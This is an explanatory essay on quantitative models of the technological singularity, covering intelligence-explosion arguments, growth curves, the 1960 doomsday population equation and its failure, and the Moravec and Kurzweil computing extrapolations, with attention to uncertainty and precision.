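# Quantitative models of the technological singularity and how far their precision can be trusted

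## What a singularity model says and where its numbers come from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast that human affairs cannot continue in their present form. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958 when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took it up in a 1983 opinion article. Researchers have tried to quantify the idea for about as long. They have drawn trend lines through computing power, fitted curves to thousands of years of population figures, written equations for AI systems that help build better AI systems, and simulated the result. Much of this work produces a predicted date, or a probability that some event will happen by a given date.

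A singularity model combines a quantity that grows (such as world population, the computing power a dollar buys, or the skill of an AI system), a rule for how fast it grows, and the numbers that go into the rule. The date follows by arithmetic, which is rarely the weak point. The formula can give a date to the nearest day even if those numbers are guesses, so how far to trust the date depends on the rule and the numbers.

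### Meanings of the word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) found nine meanings of "singularity" in use, four of which matter most for quantitative models.

The broadest claim, called accelerating change, is that technology grows exponentially or faster and that the economy and society change with it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known proponent. The claim concerns technology as a whole and doesn't require a machine smarter than a person. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a strong form in which technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves and is therefore fairly predictable.

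The second meaning of "singularity" is a limit to prediction, which is close to the opposite of the first. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because minds greater than human ones would be steering events. If he is right, a curve can at most describe the approach to that point.

The other two are the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, and the finite-time singularity, a date at which the quantity being modeled becomes infinite. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense of the word, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who found infinite progress plausible, and he complained that the shared name leads critics to dismiss the whole subject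 as unphysical.

Some writers use "singularity" for the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Sandberg cites a fit to the history of physics that puts this moment in 1925. Two models that give different dates may therefore not disagree, since the dates may refer to different events.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people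 need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Chalmers reasons that a machine more intelligent than any human is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than anything humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. The series continues only if each machine actually designs its successor, which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop. The argument also assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it between systems.

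Good's argument contains no quantities. Each machine could improve on the last by a smaller amount. If the first successor gains one unit of intelligence, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the series goes on forever but the total gain never reaches two. This is consistent with Good's premises, which also don't specify how long each round takes. That time matters as much as the size of the gain. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The machines need only get faster, not more intelligent. A speed explosion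 and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other, although they would reinforce each other.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the open question as one about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The Chicago pile ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's parallel cases for AI range from a "fizzle", in which each gain is harder to get than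 the last and progress stalls, through a gradual speed-up of the economy, to an explosion.

Enrico Fermi, who led the pile experiment, could calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layer of uranium bricks because he understood uranium atoms and neutrons. Nobody understands the space of possible thinking machines that well, so Yudkowsky concludes that calculations as exact as Fermi's are out of reach, though it might still be possible to tell whether returns lie above or below the threshold.

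Sandberg surveyed the field and found many models of fast economic growth and a "notable lack" of models of an intelligence explosion. Equations for self-reinforcing AI research have since become common, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that many of them track how much AI labour a given amount of computing yields. They describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, rather than how intelligent the systems become, which is harder to quantify.

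### Four families of curve

Most singularity models use one of four growth curves. In exponential growth, the quantity grows in proportion to its size, so the doubling time stays constant. Logistic growth starts the same way, but its growth rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling, producing an S-shaped curve. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before a finite-time singularity, the date at which the quantity would become infinite. Double-exponential growth falls between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Its growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the quantity eventually exceeds any exponential but stays finite at every date.

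Two hypothetical quantities start at 1 and initially grow at a continuously compounded rate of 35% a year. One is exponential, and the other follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.35t), where t is time in years. After one year the exponential has reached 1.42 and the hyperbola 1.54. After two years they have reached 2.01 and 3.33, and after 2.8 years, 2.66 and 50. The hyperbola becomes infinite at 2.86 years, before the exponential has tripled. The table adds a double exponential and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, both with the same starting value and initial growth rate.

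| Years | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.76 | 3.33 |
| 2.8 | 2.65 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 |
| 5 | 5.59 | 5.75 | 116 | no value |

After six months, the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 2%, a gap that modest measurement error would hide. The hyperbola rises clearly above the exponential in the second year, but after two years it is still only about a fifth above the double exponential, which has no singularity. By then, 70% of the time until the hyperbola becomes infinite has passed. The logistic curve's ceiling takes even longer to show. After ten years the exponential has reached 33 and the logistic curve 26, and after twenty years they have reached 1,097 and 92. A forecaster with early data can therefore fit several of these curves about equally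 well, and her choice among them determines whether she predicts an infinity, a plateau or neither.

On ordinary axes, the exponential, the double exponential, the hyperbola and the first half of the logistic curve look alike, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. The apparent "knee" of an exponential is an effect of scale and moves when one stretches the vertical axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, an exponential is a straight line. A logistic curve starts out straight and gradually levels off. The double exponential and the hyperbola both bend upward, but only the hyperbola rises without limit as it approaches a finite date.

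### What an infinity in a model means

Some economists have rejected any equation that implies infinite population or infinite computing power, because neither is possible. Sandberg discusses Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who in 2007 required that knowledge in a plausible model never reach infinity in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. For the simple growth equation they studied, only exponential growth meets both conditions.

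Sandberg answers that no one should expect such an abstract model to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take to mark where the theories stop applying. Exponential growth in the use of resources must end too, because even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, yet economists still use exponentials. Ord argues similarly that even if a hyperbola fits only a short stretch of time, it could still cover a vast range of capability, because so much of its rise comes late.

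This defence seems right, but if the model fails before the infinite date, that date no longer forecasts an event. It is only the latest date by which something outside the model must have intervened, and the model can't be used to work out when that would happen. In the worked example, a limit at 50 would stop the hyperbolic growth three weeks before the infinite date, while a limit at 3 would stop it almost a year before, with little explosion.

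### Where the numbers come from

The most familiar source of these numbers is the record of computing power and, more recently, of what AI systems can do. If a trend holds, it gives the year in which some quantity passes a chosen mark. Vinge relied largely on the steady improvement of hardware when he wrote that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. But a trend line cannot show that passing the mark will bring about anything in particular. Chalmers, writing in 2010, thought hardware was a poor guide to dates because he expected the main obstacle to be finding the right algorithms.

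The second kind of evidence is historical. World population and output have sped up over the very long run, but this is at most a precedent for growth that accelerates for a long time as more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. Whether AI systems would speed up AI research in the same way is a separate question, and Sandberg judged that historical data probably can't be used to support or dispute an intelligence explosion. Data sets of historical "turning points" are also biased toward recent events, which are better documented and feel more dramatic than remote ones.

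Runs of self-improving programs come closest to Good's mechanism. Over a series of rounds, a program changes itself, its successor or the code that trains it, and receives a score after each round. The scores show whether the gains grew or shrank. A run can establish only how well that program did on that measure with the computing power it had, not how a research field would progress, because a field also has to choose its problems and check its answers.

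The available figures often do not measure the quantities in a model's equations. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI-agent running time for each human workday in its research organisation by mid-August 2026. This ratio measures activity, but the model uses the amount of effective research labour the agents contributed.

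### Uncertainty and precision

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model, assuming the model's form is right. Li and colleagues illustrate it with an equation for self-improving software and a doubling time of 4.5 months, values they chose only as an example. Depending on what "doubling time" means, the equation reaches infinity 11.54, 16.65 or 19.00 months from the start. These results are given to a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours, but the choice of definition can change them by more than half a year.

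Intrinsic randomness is the spread that remains when the model's form and all its values are known. In the same paper, improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, as discoveries do. If each one doubles capability, the paper's formulas give an average wait of 19 months with a standard deviation of about 7 months. If each adds only 10%, the standard deviation falls to a little over 2 months, because the random gaps between many small improvements average out.

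Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a model has the right form, variables and causes, and it is the hardest kind to quantify. Theodore Modis, a forecaster, collected evolutionary turning points from many sources and found that a logistic curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of such shifts doubles every decade. Refining the parameters of either model would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about the form of the curve. Running one model thousands of times with varied inputs likewise gives a range of dates that is valid only if the model's form is right.

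Precision is how narrow or finely stated an estimate is, and accuracy is how close it comes to the truth. An estimate can have one without the other. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, which was more precise than Vinge's 25-year window but wrong, and he later disowned the prediction. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such forecasts come true. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. None did, but this alone hardly shows that he was badly calibrated, since a forecaster who says "more probable than not" should expect to be wrong fairly often. A first intelligence explosion can happen only once, so we have to judge a forecaster's calibration by their record on other questions.

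Of the three properties, precision is the only one that anyone can achieve without good evidence. Sandberg mentions a formula, based on five data points, in which the dates of the great shifts in human thought converge on 2053. A better-known fit from 1960 used two millennia of population figures and gave an exact date of Friday, 13 November 2026.

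## How a fitted curve produced the date 13 November 2026

That fit appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. The five-page *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) turns an assumption about how people cooperate into an equation, fits the equation to estimates of world population, and calculates the date at which the equation gives an infinite population. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who also worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The date has now passed, so we can compare each step with what happened.

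### An equation for people who cooperate

A population's growth rate is its births minus its deaths, per person per year. Biologists often model populations with the logistic curve because growth slows as crowded animals compete for food and become easier prey. The curve fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes reasonably well.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be an exception, because they communicate. They put the point in terms of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Individuals who can't communicate compete with one another, but those who can will form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player against nature. A larger coalition may be better at holding off hazards and raising living standards, so each extra person would raise the growth rate. (The economist Michael Kremer later gave this feedback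 an economic form, in which more people produce more inventions.)

They wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. Multiplying by N gives the number of people added per year:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the year, K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k, and t₀ is the year in which the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. The authors named t₀ "doomsday". Every positive value of k produces such a year, so the choice of equation guaranteed a singularity and the data affected only its date.

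### What the data gave

The authors searched the literature and kept 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after dropping figures that seemed to be copied from one another. They then fitted a curve by least squares, which chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

| Constant | Fitted value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
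| t₀ (year) | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 |
| K | 1.79 × 10¹¹ | ± 0.14 × 10¹¹ |
| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The root-mean-square deviation, roughly the typical gap between an estimate and the curve, was about 7%, which is small for estimates that go back to antiquity. Because k is so close to 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀, and the doubling time is about half the years left. The doubling time was 33 years in 1960. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives doubling times of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

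The authors argued that they were extrapolating only a little, because doomsday was just 4% further along the calendar than their last data point. But the population on their fitted curve, which had multiplied 28 times in the two millennia up to 1958, still had to grow without limit in the remaining 69 years.

They also claimed that Charlemagne, given the equation and the population figures available to him, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years. If we date the three rulers to 800, 1600 and 1800, each of these four errors is between 13% and 26% of the time then left. An error that stays near a fifth of the remaining time shrinks as the date approaches, whether or not the equation is any good, so the shrinking errors don't show that the forecast was closing in on the right date.

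### From 2026.87 to a Friday

Taken literally, 2026.87 is about midday on 14 November. But a figure rounded to two decimals could stand for anything from 2026.865 to 2026.875, so the 13th was one of five possible dates, from 12 to 16 November. The stated error of ±5.50 years gives a far wider range, from May 2021 to May 2032, or about 4,000 days. The authors didn't say whether this was one standard error. If it was, a conventional 95% range would run from about 2016 to 2037.

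13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the day a joke and points to the error of five and a half years either way. The chance of the fit landing this close to the birthday by luck is roughly one in seventy, and nobody seems to have recorded whether it did or whether the second decimal was adjusted to match.

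Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population either. Time (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth leads to. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks its larger point was that past data can't be used to predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. In another of the paper's jokes, the authors ran the formula backward and found that a first human, "Adam", would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. But they seem to have meant the curve itself seriously, since they used it to argue for cutting the birth rate.

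### Three decades of apparent success

The table sets the formula beside rounded United Nations estimates, both in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science* whose titles reflect this, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula came closer in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections did. Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994) put the population at about 5.6 billion, which is also the formula's value for that year. By then the formula's value was overtaking the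 real population. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk notes, while the formula required it to climb from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. The average rates over those thirty years were still close, about 1.9% in reality and 2.0% in the formula. Because a total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate, the population figures still seemed to confirm the formula long after growth had begun to slow. A comparison of growth rates could have shown the failure in the 1980s.

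After 2000, the mismatch between the formula and actual population growth was obvious. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) put recent growth at about 0.85% a year, while the formula required 34%. On 13 October 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gave the UN population figure as around 8.3 billion, while the formula's value for that day was two trillion.

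### Births and deaths

Population growth can speed up because people have more children or because fewer people die, and the 1960 equation does not distinguish the two. The acceleration came mainly from fewer deaths. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes it to medicine, hygiene and food production, which kept more children alive, rather than to larger families. As mortality fell, parents had fewer children, especially where contraception and city life spread. Falling mortality could not have sped up growth forever, because a death rate can't go below zero. Once deaths could fall no further, only rising births could have kept growth accelerating, but the global birth rate has fallen to about half its 1960 level.

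Birth rates also limit how fast a population can grow, and even very high national rates have been only about 5% of the population a year. Even if nobody died, matching the formula from 2007 onward would have required a higher birth rate than that. The formula therefore had to fail about two decades before its singularity, however well people cooperated.

Von Foerster and colleagues proposed controlling population with a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat that would cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Cohen objects in Gibbs that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a little unfair, since the paper discusses birth control, but it is entirely true of the equation, in which the growth rate depends only on the size of the population. Population is still rising,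 and the UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

### Projection or forecast

Objections came quickly, and *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that some researchers called the conclusions nonsensical and plainly absurd. According to IBTimes UK, critics also complained that the model took too little account of practical limits on how fast a human population can grow, and the ceiling on births shows they were right. The authors replied in *Science* in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

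In demography, a projection works out what follows if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper contains both. Its subtitle projects an infinite population if growth continues as it had for two thousand years, and the arithmetic is sound. The paper also claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years, which is a forecast because it drops that condition.

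The ±5.50 years attached to the projected date covers parameter uncertainty, which comes from scatter in the population figures. It excludes structural uncertainty, the possibility that growth would stop following the equation. Growth did stop following it, and by 2020 the formula gave a population more than three times too high. The 7% deviation measures how well the curve fits existing data, so it could not show that this would happen. A better count of the ancient world's population might have narrowed the error range without making the forecast any more accurate.

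### A refit with modern data

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fitted the population record again, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko plotted 1 divided by the population against time. On this graph, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity, so any departure from hyperbolic growth shows up as a bend.

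From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, not far from the 1960 result. Yakovenko dates the start of this fast growth to around 1700 and links it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Earlier growth was also faster than exponential, but much slower than this, and the curve fitted to it has its singularity in 3130. On these figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's reign would have missed 2026 by about eleven centuries, not 110 years. After 2000 the points bend away from zero.

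Even among curves with a singularity, the data fit a wide range of dates. Yakovenko cites a 2001 analysis by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried singularity years of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* gives 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 as another reasonable fit by eye. A modest change in the exponent can therefore move the date by decades, well outside the 1960 error range.

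Yakovenko himself replaces the infinity with a peak. Borrowing a technique from quantum physics, he changes the formula near the singularity to

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

where C plays the part of K and τ, which he fits at 32 years, sets how broad the peak is. When t₀ − t is much larger than τ, this is almost the same as the hyperbola. At t₀ it reaches a maximum of C/τ, or 8.23 billion people in 2030, and it then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

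The UN figure that DeGeurin gives for October 2026 is already above that maximum. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. They stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, however, and growth of 0.85% a year would have taken them past 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. He accepts that the decline may come a decade or two later than 2030 and argues that this would not change his main findings. His peak falls in 2030 because his formula always puts it in the year when the hyperbola would have become infinite. Like the 1960 equation, the formula has no separate term for how many children people decide to have.

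## Plotting computing power and turning it into a date

World population stopped following a hyperbola decades ago, but the computing power a dollar buys has kept growing for more than a century. To turn this growth into a date, a forecaster plots a measure such as operations per second per $1,000 of hardware on a logarithmic axis, fits a straight line, and extends it. The date is the year in which the line crosses a chosen threshold, usually an estimate of the human brain's computing power.

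For a straight line, the crossing takes one equation. If the measure now stands at C and doubles every D years, it reaches a threshold T after

D × log₂(T/C) years

The predicted date depends on the threshold only through its logarithm. A factor of a thousand is almost exactly ten doublings, so a thousandfold error in the threshold moves the date by 20 years if the doubling time D is two years, and by 10 years if it is one. An error in D can move the date further because the whole wait is proportional to D.

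### Moravec's retina

In one of the best-known graphs of this kind, from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). To estimate the power needed to match the brain, he started with the retina, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina makes about 10 million detections of edges and motion a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

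Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, so the comparison only weakly supports the estimate.

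The doubling time had shrunk from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran at just over 100 MIPS, according to Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, so the threshold was a millionfold away, or 20 doublings. At those three doubling times, computers would reach it in 2037, 2027 or 2017, and Moravec's own estimate was the 2020s.

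The choice of $1,000 matters too. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his threshold, but he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how his forecasts had changed over three decades:

| Forecast made | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
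|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The brain estimate rose a hundredfold, which is fewer than seven doublings. The assumed budget fell from billions of dollars to a thousand, which is more than twenty halvings. Most of the slippage therefore came from Moravec's lower assumed budget rather than his higher brain estimate.

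He had good reason to worry about budgets, because a graph of power per dollar can't show a stall caused by smaller budgets. From 1960 to 1990, the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, as researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations about as fast as computing got cheaper.

### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's graph bends upward. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a double exponential. With S for calculations per second per $1,000 and Y for the year, it is

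log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11

He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, that much computing costs $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. The power of ten billion brains, his figure for the human race, costs $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059.

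Kurzweil claimed that even a brain estimate wrong by orders of magnitude would shift these dates by relatively few years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that imitating what each brain region does takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating the details of every neuron and connection takes 10¹⁹. The dates use the lower figure. With the higher one, his formula puts the threshold around 2031 instead of 2023.

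So the claim holds on his own curve, whose doubling time is about eleven months by 2023, but it doesn't account for errors in the curve itself. If we start from the formula's value for 2000 and assume a constant two-year doubling time, computing power reaches 10¹⁶ around 2044. Assuming that growth keeps speeding up therefore makes the date about two decades earlier, a far larger shift than the thousandfold gap between the two brain estimates causes.

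Kurzweil also changed his measure in 2000, when he began counting the simple calculations of a neural network. He expected these to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations, and he estimated that the switch made the projected date about six years earlier.

Kurzweil explained the acceleration by a feedback: better computers help people learn how to build better computers. This alone gives exponential growth, but spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth double-exponential. Sandberg asks why spending should grow on a fixed schedule. If better technology also raised spending, the same equations would give a finite-time singularity. The 2005 appendix considers growth laws with a singularity, but Kurzweil sets them aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine and thinks the data match a double exponential.

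Hardware has since fallen behind the curve. The newsletter *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, even on Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the forecast 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The formula reaches that lower level in 2016, so hardware was six or seven years late. Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, lowers the estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. This roughly cancels the hardware shortfall, so $1,000 of computing still matches the brain estimate near 2023.

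Kurzweil hasn't changed his main predicted dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California website, reports his repeated claims that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. In a talk transcribed on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he traces the 2029 date to the computing data he had in 1999.

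Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity depends on a second threshold. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argues that the world will spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing by 2030, and that by the mid-2040s each $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains. A year's purchases would then total 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of humanity. But the calculation doesn't justify choosing a billion as the multiple, and a million would give an earlier date and a trillion a later one. The appendix also projects that computing won't reach the required price until 2049, four years after the predicted singularity.

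### Milestones on two logarithmic axes

Kurzweil drew another well-known graph from historical milestones, running from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that falls toward the present, as if history were speeding up toward a climax.

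A list of events can produce such a line whether or not anything is accelerating. Suppose a historian picks one turning point from a billion years ago, another from 100 million years ago, another from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of its age, so the points lie on a straight line. The historian only has to choose about the same number of events from each tenfold stretch of the past, and the usual bias toward recent events encourages that. Sandberg adds that people can easily pick events that fit their expectations without noticing.

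Logarithmic axes also make misfits hard to see. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, a gap twice as long as the line predicts is plotted only 3% of the axis's height away from the line. Because the graph measures age from the present, the line always converges on the date the graph was drawn, so the same kind of list made in 1900 would have shown history converging on 1900.

Even taken at face value, the line doesn't support Kurzweil's reading that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. If the gap between shifts is proportional to how long ago they happened, growth is hyperbolic, and the rate doubles each time that age halves, from 20 years ago to 10 and then from 10 to 5. A rate that doubles every decade would give a straight line only if time were on a linear axis.

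Modis fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the same milestones by converting the gaps between them into complexity. He assumed that each milestone added complexity in inverse proportion to the wait for the next one. The milestones are closest together near the end of the record, so complexity grows fastest there. A logistic curve grows fastest at its midpoint, so his fit puts the present about halfway up. Confirming the slowdown that the curve predicts would have required later milestones spaced further apart, and the record contained none.

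According to Sandberg, Modis's 2006 reply to Kurzweil, *The Singularity Myth*, criticized both the method and the independence of the data. When events in one list are copied from another, a pattern looks better supported than it is. Modis had used the same data, so the objection also weakens his own curve.

### How far a trend strays from its line

When quantities have been measured, researchers can at least test which curve fits. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six measures of storage, data transmission and computing speed, including their costs. Five of the six data series go back to the nineteenth century. The team kept only record-setting machines and fitted a family of curves that are exponential when a parameter, λ, is zero and hyperbolic when it is negative. λ was negative by a statistically significant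 amount in all six cases, so Kurzweil and Moravec were right that computing had grown faster than exponentially.

But the singularity dates were too uncertain to be of any use. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a double exponential and a broken exponential, which is two exponentials joined at a break. All these curves lay close together over the period with data and diverged widely beyond it. On a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, the broken exponential ranked best in five of the six cases, and the double exponential ranked behind the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best. The team also distrusted the broken exponential for forecasting, because the trend might break again.

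A forecaster who settles for a plain exponential can still ask how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put themselves in the position of past forecasters, extended the cost trends of 53 technologies, and compared the results with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error is then

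(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, m is the number of yearly changes in the record, and both terms are in units of the variance of the yearly shocks. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the slope from a limited record. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and the slope term is larger for longer forecasts.

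In their transistor data, the price fell by half about every 17 months over 38 years, and the typical yearly shock was 0.24 on a natural-log scale. By the formula, a 20-year forecast from those data would typically miss the price by a factor of four, which moves a crossing date by a little under three years. A 20-year forecast from only five yearly changes would typically miss the date by almost seven years.

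Actual errors were larger than this simple version predicts, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the long-record figure from under three years to nearly four. At the transistor's pace, a thousandfold uncertainty in the threshold makes the date uncertain by about 14 years, so the brain estimate is a larger source of uncertainty than the trend.

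The test may also make trend lines look more reliable than they are. The study started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which to drop. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this.

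None of these fits shows that the passage of time causes the progress. Under Wright's law, costs fall with the total amount ever produced, so a slump in production would slow the trend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues found in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) that this law and a plain time trend forecast about equally well, since the two are indistinguishable when production grows exponentially. In a 2017 follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend. Past data are therefore little help in predicting what would happen to a computing trend if investment stopped growing.

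### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when hardware would match a working brain. Modern AI systems also have to be trained, which takes far more computing than running them once. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, that used the computing needed for training as its threshold. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

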